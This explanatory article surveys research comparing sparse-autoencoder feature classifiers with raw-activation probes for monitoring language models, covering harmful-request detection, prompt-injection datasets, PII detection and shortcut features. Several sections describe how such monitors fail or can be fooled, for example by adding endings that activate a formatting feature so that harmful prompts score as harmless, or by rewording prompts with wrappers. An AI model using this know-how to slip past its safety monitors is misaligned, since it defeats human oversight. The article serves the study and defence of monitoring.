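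The practitioner's procedure doesn't work for the last two conditions, because the validation data have the same wrong labels or unrepresentative texts as the training data. For those conditions, the researchers compared a single feature classifier directly with logistic regression on raw activations.

Some of the same researchers were more optimistic in an early forum post. They reported that feature classifiers beat methods using raw activations in 27% of the combinations of task and training-set size, and in 35% of those with very little data. With badly corrupted labels, feature classifiers won on more than 60% of the tasks. The result for scarce data is compatible with the later finding of no average gain, because feature classifiers had both their largest wins and their largest losses when examples were few. Practitioners can benefit from the wins only if they know in advance where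 they will occur, and a small validation set predicts this poorly. The researchers also chose the dictionary for the post by how often it beat the raw methods on test data, which the later procedure rules out.

The tests under distribution shift covered only eight tasks, but their results contradicted the main hope for features. In three of the tasks, the researchers translated the test texts into another language. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, by contrast, features had their clearest advantage on translated prompts. The difference may come from the tasks. A detector for one English phrase can rely on the words themselves, while a detector for bioweapons requests has to draw on broader concepts that a model is more likely to represent in several languages.

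Better dictionaries might change the results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Classifiers trained on features from the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Classifiers also did better when the dictionary had more active features per token, which is consistent with sparser dictionaries leaving out useful information.

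### How pooling changes the winner

Anthropic found an early advantage for features using maximum pooling, while the results above used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on 60 tasks, pooling features over the whole text, and counted how often a feature classifier beat the methods that use raw activations.

| Feature classifier reads | Raw probe reads | Tasks won by features |
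|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| all tokens, by maximum pooling | last token | 19.6% |
| last token or all tokens | last token or all tokens, by attention pooling | 8.7% |

In the middle row, only the features use the whole text. When the raw probe also uses the whole text, through attention pooling, the features' win rate falls from 19.6% to 8.7%. With 60 tasks, that is a difference of only six or seven tasks, but individual AUC scores show the same effect.

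| Task | Raw probe, last token | Best feature classifier | Raw probe, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Physics, true or false | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| A news category | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |

The column for features gives the highest test score among several versions, which biases the comparison in their favor. Even so, the third column reverses the conclusion, suggested by the first two, that features are better at detecting hate speech. On the news task, features stay ahead.

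Gallifant and colleagues found more favorable results for features, which outperformed both raw activations and simple word counts in safety-related classification tasks. The feature classifiers reached a macro F1 above 0.8. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the separate classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. However, their features summed activity over every token in the text, while the raw activations came from the last token only, a limitation that Kantamneni and colleagues point out. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested binarized features, which Gallifant and colleagues recommend, and found no significant benefit.

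Pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies also used different models, datasets, feature-selection methods and classifiers, and any of these could contribute. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that both teams examined pooling. It proposes an experiment that would vary the pooling, feature selection and classifier while holding the model, layer, data, labels and amount of tuning fixed. Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on pooling is the comparison within Kantamneni and colleagues' study, because the same researchers applied different baselines to the same tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise anyone with a known target to begin with a well-tuned raw probe.

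### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind chose a task they expected to favor features. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples. The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless prompts that sound toxic.

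The probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature consistently came close. Classifiers with five or more features closed most of the gap and were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the remaining gap.

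Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. They try to explain the result by distinguishing noise from spurious correlations. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the training examples, such as a word that happens to appear in just the harmful ones. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original datasets but not elsewhere, for example when one dataset always uses a certain format. Enough data eliminates noise, and both kinds of classifier did well on new prompts from the original datasets, so noise can't explain why feature classifiers did worse than probes on other datasets. Limiting a classifier to a few features doesn't especially protect it from spurious correlations, because a dictionary may represent a format as cleanly as it represents danger.

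Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, because it depends partly on what the labelers counted as harmful. Or it may be a simple combination of concepts that the dictionary learned badly or missed. The team suspects that several of these causes contribute.

The experiment had little chance of showing an advantage for features, because the raw probe already scored 0.999. It would take a harder task to show whether features can help where raw probes perform poorly. The researchers had also used features to find and remove formatting differences between the original datasets before the comparison, and they think this probably helped the raw probe too. The result still matters to operators, because the raw probe was both simpler and better at a task many of them care about.

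In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs, partly because of the probing result. Other groups had also found that features did worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge from models and at steering them, and the successes seemed to come from narrow tasks. The team thought transcoders and crosscoders were also unlikely to transform interpretability soon. It did not call SAEs useless, and Google released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries nine months later. The team also concluded that probes on raw activations could already be used to monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

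Evidence from other behaviours also mostly favours raw activations. Smith and colleagues mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which raw probes outperformed feature classifiers at detecting deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 benchmark on steering a model to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average raw activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while the same method applied to features scored 42.3. Part of that gap may come from the choice of layer, since dictionaries were available for only five of the model's layers, and steering is a different task from detection.

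### Personal information in messages to Rakuten

The most favorable result for features comes from a deployed product. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal information from the messages people send to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies built a detector for this information in 2025. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

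Rakuten could not train a classifier on its customers' private details, so the training data had to be synthetic. The classifier also had to work in English and Japanese, be cheap enough to run on every message, and miss as few of these details as possible. Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model working alongside the one that answered the customer. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12 of this small model, using English and Japanese text. The classifier then labelled each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

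Goodfire compared classifiers that took features as inputs with probes on raw activations, including some with attention pooling. It also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, to detect personal details. Goodfire trained all of them for this task on synthetic data. The main measure was recall, the share of the personal details present that the detector finds. For an exact match, the detector must mark exactly the right tokens, and for a partial match, at least half of them. If it marks six of the ten tokens in an address, that counts as a partial match but leaves four tokens of the address in the message.

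The feature classifier had higher recall than all the raw probes, by an especially wide margin on real messages. Attention pooling helped the raw probes, but they still did worse. The fine-tuned DeBERTa model equaled the feature classifier on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. So features were the better way to read Llama's activations for this task, but they did not produce a better detector than ordinary fine-tuning.

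Goodfire offers four possible reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. One is that the change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts other researchers tested. This is plausible because the real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal details. However, nobody has measured the shifts on a common scale.

Goodfire's main dictionary was also relatively small, with 8 features for each number in the activation vector, whereas most earlier studies used about 32. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts into narrower features, which may generalize badly when the classifier has few training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Dictionary size made little difference in their tests under normal conditions, and their smallest dictionary had fewer than 5 features per number. But they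 did not vary the size under distribution shift.

Another difference is that Goodfire's classifier labels each token separately, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. If a feature is active on the digits of a phone number, the classifier can use it on those same tokens, without a pooling step that could lose the information.

Finally, much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. On synthetic test data, features beat raw activations in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. This fits the explanation well, although the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a larger dictionary, with 32 features per number. Features won even with the larger dictionary, which is a further reason to doubt that a small one was essential.

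The type of classifier may matter too. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees, and chose a random forest (which combines the predictions of many trees) for features and boosted trees for raw activations. Tree-based classifiers tend to give features an advantage over raw activations, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. Goodfire reports that its choices worked best for each kind of input, but not whether it compared classifiers on synthetic or real messages. If it used synthetic ones, a simpler raw probe that scored worse on them might have done better on real messages. The attention probes provide a partial check, since they did not use trees and also did worse than the feature classifier.

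Goodfire estimates that its detector was 10 times cheaper than prompting GPT-5 Mini to do the same job and 500 times cheaper than prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. When prompted to find personal information, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the feature classifier reading the same model's activations. Both comparisons are good reasons to use a model's activations, but neither shows that features are better than raw activations. Goodfire says that the savings apply equally to raw probes.

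Goodfire argues against simply fine-tuning DeBERTa because an operator who already runs the small model can add detectors for new categories with almost no extra compute and without disturbing the existing ones. Raw probes share this advantage, but features may also let the operator see what a detector relies on. Goodfire says its early checks found the features very interpretable, but it did not publish those checks. Rakuten deployed the feature classifier, which Goodfire calls the first known case of a company using SAEs for this kind of safeguard.

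### Do the failures count against the dictionaries?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagree about what the harmful-intent result implies. Marks copied their exchange from X into the comments on the team's post.

According to Nanda, researchers had hoped SAEs would break activations completely into crisp, meaningful concepts. If they did, classifiers built from those concepts should have generalized better to unfamiliar prompts. He would have been satisfied with features that did slightly worse than raw probes. A large gap suggests to him that the dictionaries lack the right concepts, either because the SAEs are poor or because harmful intent is not one of the model's real concepts. Either way, he counts it against SAEs if they fail at a task people care about and a raw probe succeeds.

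Marks replies that the experiment instead tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few concepts. That could be false even if an SAE were perfect and left no residual. Judging harmful intent well might still require small contributions from dozens of features, and a classifier restricted to 20 would lose the rest. Marks thinks there was never much reason to expect sparse classifiers to win. He also doesn't count a probe on raw activations as an interpretability method if researchers use it only to classify, so he thinks a loss to one by SAE classifiers should lower expectations for interpretability in general more than for SAEs in particular.

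Marks is right about the sparse classifiers, but his objection doesn't cover the whole DeepMind study. The team's probes on SAE reconstructions could use every feature in the dictionary, and they still did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations. A complete dictionary would have lost no information, so this result is evidence against those SAEs. It doesn't show how much of the sparse classifiers' shortfall came from the lost information and how much from the limit on the number of features.

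Another commenter questioned whether labels written by people are a fair test. A model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. A raw probe adapts to the benchmark's definition, while a feature might match the model's concept and score lower as a result. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would better test how well features describe the model, but an operator with a fixed definition of harm still needs a detector that follows that definition.

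Marks thinks a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with language models in place of people. They took three tasks on which feature classifiers had done badly under distribution shift and had one model describe the eight most useful features for each task. Another model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but they concluded that the third task needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

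Marks's example is earlier work in which he and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier of people's professions by excluding features related to gender. They had no examples labelled to separate gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but doesn't think this defeats the general argument. He expects features to be most valuable where data can't separate the behaviour an operator wants from one that looks the same. For example, a model might give the answer it believes, or the answer it expects the user to believe. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating the missing data as they now put into interpretability.

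## Do readable features expose a classifier's mistakes?

A classifier can score well for bad reasons, and testing won't reveal them if the test texts have the same flaws as the training texts. With a feature classifier, a person can read the features behind a decision and look for any that make no sense. Researchers have found real flaws this way, but in several of the best-studied cases an ordinary probe or a short list of words did about as well.

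### How to read a classifier

An analyst starts with the features that have the largest positive and negative coefficients, though a large coefficient matters little if the feature is almost never active. The analyst then reads the texts on which each feature is most active and asks whether the feature is a proper reason for the classifier's decision.

Statistics can't settle that question. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes a way to find shortcuts in text classifiers, treats an attribute $a$ as spuriously correlated with a label $y$ if, in the training data,

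$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

Both the name of a dangerous pathogen and an irrelevant formatting habit meet this definition, so someone who knows the task has to decide which of them the classifier may use. *UNMASK* also separates correlations that exist in the data from those that a classifier uses. A feature classifier's coefficients help identify the correlations it uses, because a feature with a coefficient of zero can't affect the verdict.

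Reading the texts a feature fires on is safer than relying on its name. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, checked such names systematically. On one task, 46% of SAE features passed a standard test, compared with 25% of neurons and 20% of random directions. On a harder test, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4%. SAE features were easier to name than neurons or random directions, but most still failed each test.

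### A formatting feature that predicted harmlessness

Bricken and colleagues read their bioweapons classifiers this way. When they trained on synthetic prompts, they often saw one feature with a large negative coefficient, which pushed the classifier toward labeling a prompt harmless. The feature was active on instructions for formatting an academic publication, although formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

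The training data explained the coefficient. In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a large majority of those prompts were harmless. Suppose it is active on 120 of 1,000 prompts, 96 harmless and 24 harmful. A prompt with academic formatting is then four times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so training rewards a classifier for using the formatting.

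Bricken and colleagues then tested how much this cue could affect classification. They took 300 harmful prompts from the training data that both the feature classifier and the raw probe scored as harmful. They made three versions of each prompt, each with a different added ending that strongly activated the feature. Both classifiers scored almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. The raw probe doesn't use the dictionary, so it had evidently learned a similar pattern directly from the activations.

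For comparison, they looked for cues in the raw probe's own coefficients. They picked the entries of the activation vector with the largest coefficients, read the texts on which those entries were most active, and built endings from phrases that recurred in them. These endings had far less effect on either classifier, and the vast majority of the harmful prompts kept their label.

Reading features therefore worked much better than reading single raw entries. This is a weak comparison, though, because a single entry usually has no clear meaning. A fairer one would run the whole raw probe over a large collection of text and look at where its score is highest and lowest. The experiment also covered only one cue and used prompts that the classifiers had already seen in training. Reading features helps a defender find a weakness, but it would also help an attacker who has access to them.

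### Why deleting the feature lowered the scores

Bricken and colleagues tried the obvious fix of removing the feature, setting its activation to zero and retraining the classifier. Performance fell on several of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on the human-written prompts.

The scores could have fallen even if the feature was a bad basis for classification. If a test set pairs academic formatting with harmlessness, as the training set did, a classifier that stops using this shortcut will score lower. Bricken and colleagues therefore suspect that several of their datasets share the flaw. But deleting a proper feature would also lower the scores, so the scores alone can't justify the deletion. An operator who picked whichever classifier scored higher on the synthetic tests would keep the one that uses the shortcut.

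The human-written prompts are a better guide, and deleting the feature did not improve performance on them, perhaps because few of them mention academic formatting. A more direct test would add the three endings to the harmful prompts again and check whether the retrained classifier still labels them correctly. Bricken and colleagues report no such test. The classifier could fail it, because it might rely instead on other features that respond to the same instructions.

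### Ordinary probes find the same flaws

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for flaws in the datasets behind their 113 tasks. For each task, they found the single feature that classified best and had a language model describe it. Some descriptions were suspicious. For example, the best feature for recognizing headlines from the Obama administration (AUC 0.782) was active on strings of numbers.

Another task was to tell human writing from text generated by ChatGPT. One feature had an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on periods and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last token of each text, where their classifiers read the activations, and found that the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts more often in a space. They then ran a logistic regression classifier, which uses raw activations, on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. It was also most active on punctuation,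 so an analyst could have found the flaw without a dictionary.

They also examined CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. Logistic regression on raw activations also picked out such sentences. To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority opinion contradicted 25% of the labels. When CoLA's creators ran a similar check with native speakers, the disagreement was 13%, so some of the 25% may be the language models' own mistakes.

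The single feature was more accurate than a classifier with 128 features on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, and that classifier was considerably more accurate than the raw probe. A single feature has little freedom to fit wrong labels. However, all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single feature must have done worse than the others on the correctly labelled sentences. It is useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but is no better than the others as a grammar detector.

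Kantamneni and colleagues still see two reasons to prefer features for this kind of audit. First, public websites already provide descriptions and example texts for many dictionaries. Second, a raw probe produces one combined score, which tends to reveal only the dominant cue, while a feature classifier lists several cues separately. Marks, however, says that inspecting what a raw probe responds to is arguably interpretability too, so credit for the punctuation result should go to another interpretability method instead of SAEs.

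### Features that identify the dataset

Features can also be the shortcut that a classifier relies on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. He combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and several only harmless ones, so a classifier can often predict the label by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from.

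Researchers usually train a classifier on part of every dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, for each dataset in turn. This lowered the AUC of a raw-activation probe on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.996 to 0.912, and on four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Features did not consistently beat raw activations on the left-out datasets. The feature classifier's AUC on Llama was only 0.838, but on Gemma 3 27B features reached 76.2% accuracy, against 68.3% for raw activations.

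A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using features and 89.1% using raw activations. Random guessing would have an accuracy of about 6%.

To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's coefficient $w_j$ in the full classifier with its coefficient $w_j^{(-i)}$ after training without dataset $i$. A feature's retention is its worst ratio:

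$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a coefficient is 2.0 with all the datasets and drops to 0.3 when one is missing, retention is 0.15. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients on Llama were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%.

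Retention measures how much a feature depends on one dataset, and a feature can depend on one dataset and still be a good reason for a classification. Six of the shortcuts on Llama depended on a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password. A feature that properly detects such attempts would lose much of its coefficient if nearly all the examples were removed from training. A bad feature can also depend on no single dataset. Bricken and colleagues' formatting feature was tied to harmlessness in several datasets, so it could easily have survived the removal of any one of them.

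Setting the shortcut features to zero changed little. On Llama the average AUC fell by 0.1 points, and on Gemma accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Fomin concludes that other features make up for the missing ones, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the fall in performance on new datasets. When he removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify an attack.

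If features can stand in for one another, the list an analyst reads may be one of many that would have worked. For example, in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a feature classifier adapted from earlier work had an average AUC of 0.775 on multiple-choice questions, but randomly chosen features reached 0.761. Of the 711 features with nonzero coefficients, 679 exceeded the paper's threshold for the risk of being an artifact.

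Even when a classifier's verdict is correct, the list of features that contributed to it can be puzzling. Fomin gives the example of an English role-play prompt that asks about dangerous chemistry. The two largest contributions come from features described as toxic role-play (15.9) and harmful AI responses (13.4), which both fit the prompt. The third, at 10.8, comes from a feature described as non-English text or encodings. Either that description is wrong or the classifier is relying on a feature that should not count toward the verdict.

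The ten contributions that Fomin lists add up to about 59.7, but the final score of 0.896 corresponds to a total of only about 2.2 before the conversion to a probability. By his formula, the constant and all the unlisted features must therefore contribute about −57.5. A list of the top ten reasons for a verdict can thus leave out nearly everything that counts against it. Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention, which changed the top 20 for 98% of prompts, but nobody has yet tested whether people find the new lists more accurate.

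### Removing features by human judgement

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used human judgement to repair a classifier as well as inspect it. Their method, SHIFT, removes features that a person considers irrelevant to the task. They tested it on a linear probe of the small model Pythia-70M, using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training set every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

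They found 67 features in the language model that affected the probe's accuracy. After reading texts on which each feature was active, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set those to zero while the model ran. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the probe's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

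| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a probe trained on balanced data, without labels that separate gender from profession. A concept bottleneck probe, whose only inputs are a text's similarities to a set of named concepts, also needs no such labels, but it performed worse. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

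A later forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, describes a much simpler remedy that needs no dictionary. A probe trained on the biographies after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% in the worst group. Accuracy depended on the layer and was only 86.5% at the layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

The post also shows that much of SHIFT's success came from features that respond only to individual tokens. Ten of the 55 features are of this kind because they belong to the embedding, which turns each token into its starting vector. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

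Attempts to automate the experiment haven't settled whether SHIFT works more widely. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human reader with a language model. Scores with and without the model's judgements correlated at 0.81, so reading the features made fairly little difference to how the SAEs compared. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a benchmark based on SHIFT. When the benchmark removed 500 features, its score fell as the SAEs received more training, as if training made them worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the benchmark to evaluate SAEs.

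### When no labels separate the cues

Deleting words works for gender because a short list of words reveals it, and because someone already knew gender was the problem. Reading features could reveal a cue nobody had suspected, but Marks doubts that this is the main strength of features.

An operator who knows the cue and can collect labelled examples that isolate it has an easier option. If all the harmless training prompts ask for academic formatting, adding harmful prompts with the same formatting breaks the link between formatting and harmlessness, and a raw probe can learn from them too. The problem is harder when nobody can label the missing examples, which Marks and colleagues worry will happen with advanced models trained on human approval. If the people who rate answers can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, every label fits both "is correct" and "will be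 approved". Neither more labels from the same people nor a list of words would separate the two.

SHIFT could help here only if the dictionary has separate features for the two cues and a person can tell them apart. The operator would also have trouble checking the result, because the hard case has no balanced test set like the one used to confirm the repair in Bias in Bios. Researchers would first have to try the method on a problem where they know the answer and hide that answer from the person choosing the features. The forum post suggests using SHIFT to improve a deception probe, where the evidence should depend less on individual words, and comparing it with simpler methods.

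## Why do features miss cases they seem to describe?

A monitor needs both precision and recall, but the texts on which a feature is active show only its precision, because they don't include the cases it missed.

Suppose an operator receives 400 requests for dangerous instructions in a month, and a feature named for such requests is active on 100 messages. If 95 of those are real cases, the feature's precision is 95%, and anyone who reads them will think the name fits. But it was active on only 95 of the 400 requests, so its recall is about 24%.

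The other 305 requests may still have left clear traces in the model's activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent, because another feature may carry it. An operator with labelled examples can check by running two more classifiers on the missed requests, one that can use every feature in the dictionary and a raw probe. If the first catches them, other features carry the information. If only the raw probe does, the dictionary has probably lost it. If both fail, either the layer doesn't represent the concept in a form these classifiers can read, or the training examples included nothing similar to the missed requests.

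### Readable features that stay silent

Measuring a feature's recall requires true cases found without using the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used GPT-4.1-mini to write them. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those known to activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, because a bad description could have led to passages that failed to activate it.

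The main test used a dictionary of 1 million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

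Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. These averages probably overstate how sensitive features would be in monitoring, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or that often needed more context than a short passage provides. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, including rare ones that an operator may be looking for.

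Sensitivity is also a narrower measure than recall. If a feature is active on every request about explosives and on no other dangerous request, the new passages will all be about explosives and its sensitivity will be 1.0. Its recall for dangerous requests in general could still be 10%.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting divides one concept among several narrower features, as with the "San Francisco" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. If four features each cover a quarter of the dangerous requests, a monitor that uses only one of them has a recall of at most 25%, however precise that feature is.

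*A is for Absorption* (2024) provides a simple test for splitting, using classifiers that identify a word's first letter from features in Gemma Scope, Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2. Each classifier could use one feature, then two, and so on. A concept is split if adding one more feature raises the F1 score by more than a set amount. For the letter L, the score jumped with a second feature, while for N it hardly changed.

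Absorption is harder to notice. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that stays inactive on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active instead. Sparsity makes this more likely. Suppose a model represents mathematics along the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the topic is algebra. A geometry token then has the vector (1, 0) and an algebra token has (1, 1). Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both tokens exactly.

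| Dictionary | Math feature | Algebra feature | Active on the algebra token | Penalty on the algebra token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | reads the first number, writes (1, 0) | reads the second number, writes (0, 1) | both | 2 |
| With absorption | reads the first number minus the second, writes (1, 0) | reads the second number, writes (1, 1) | algebra only | about 1.4 |

The second dictionary incurs a lower sparsity penalty and uses fewer active features, so training with either a sparsity penalty or TopK favors it. Its math feature is active on geometry, arithmetic and calculus, and someone reading only those texts couldn't tell that it is inactive on algebra. The missing cases can be well known, because a topic usually has to be fairly common to get its own feature. For example, a general feature for dangerous chemicals could be inactive on one of the best-known poisons.

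In this example, no information is lost. A raw probe that reads the first number detects all mathematics, and so does a classifier that gives both features a weight of 1. Using several features can therefore address splitting and absorption, but the classifier has to find the right ones. If a narrow feature activates at 1 on 2% of positive examples and at 0 on everything else, its average differs between the classes by only 0.02, so a method that ranks features by that difference will probably leave it out.

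Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs, are designed to reduce absorption during training. A small first group of features has to reconstruct the activations without the rest, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. If the math feature is in the first group and the algebra feature is not, the math feature has to cover algebra too. But Tian and colleagues found that larger nested dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, so an operator who chooses a large, very sparse dictionary for its precise descriptions may lose recall.

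### Missing concepts and weak signals

Other misses occur because the dictionary never learned the concept. Training favors features that lower the average loss, and a rare concept has little effect on that average. A feature that lowers the squared error by 10 on one token in a million lowers the average by 0.00001. A feature that lowers the error by only 1, but on one token in a thousand, lowers the average by 0.001, a hundred times as much.

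The dictionary's settings matter too. In a synthetic experiment with 128 known concepts, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a TopK dictionary recovered 98.4% of the concepts with 20 active features and 23.4% with 50. They also note that the encoder may not activate the right direction even when the dictionary contains it. The encoder computes all the activations in one quick step, and a slower search for each input can find a better combination.

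Retraining the dictionary on text from the relevant domain gives it more examples of rare concepts, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite evidence that this helps it learn them. In DeepMind's and Anthropic's tests, however, such retraining brought only limited gains in detection. Adding a probe on the raw activations is a more direct remedy, because it doesn't depend on what the dictionary learned.

Weak signals can disappear even when the dictionary has a suitable feature. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.5. If a request only hints at its purpose and produces a signal of 0.4, the feature's activation is zero, the same as for a request with no such purpose. A classifier can't use this feature to distinguish the two requests, whatever weight it assigns. Shrinkage from a sparsity penalty can have the same effect. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and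 how strongly, avoid the shrinkage but still cut off weak signals.

With TopK, the cutoff depends on what else is present. If 64 features can be active, a feature might rank 50th on a simple sentence but 70th, at the same strength, on a sentence with more concepts. It would be active only on the simple sentence. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity in dictionaries with more active features.

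An operator can recover these signals by reading the encoder's value before the threshold or TopK is applied. That value is a weighted sum of the raw activations plus a constant, so it is effectively a raw probe whose direction comes from the SAE.

### The same request in a different wrapper

The set of active features can also change when a user presents the same request differently. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this redistribution. They altered 1,000 ordinary English prompts in six ways and used 27 published SAEs for eight language models to compare which features were active at the same word before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features active both times divided by the number active at least once. If 50 features are active each time, an overlap of 0.38 means that about 28 stay the same and 22 change.

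In a separate experiment, Mei and Ma trained feature classifiers to detect harmful prompts on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, and held out 300 for testing. They set the weights and threshold using unaltered prompts, then kept them fixed. The last two columns of the table show how often altering the test prompts changed a classifier's label.

| Change to the prompt | Overlap of active features | Verdicts changed, Gemma | Verdicts changed, Llama |
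|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting task added | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction about how to respond | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Format wrapper, such as a label | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Minor word replaced | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Nearly half of the active features changed when the researchers added context or a wrapper, but more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same. The AUC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of change. The classifiers therefore still had most of the information they use. The number of features that changed also poorly predicted how many verdicts changed. On Llama, extra punctuation changed slightly more verdicts than a format wrapper did, although it changed far fewer features.

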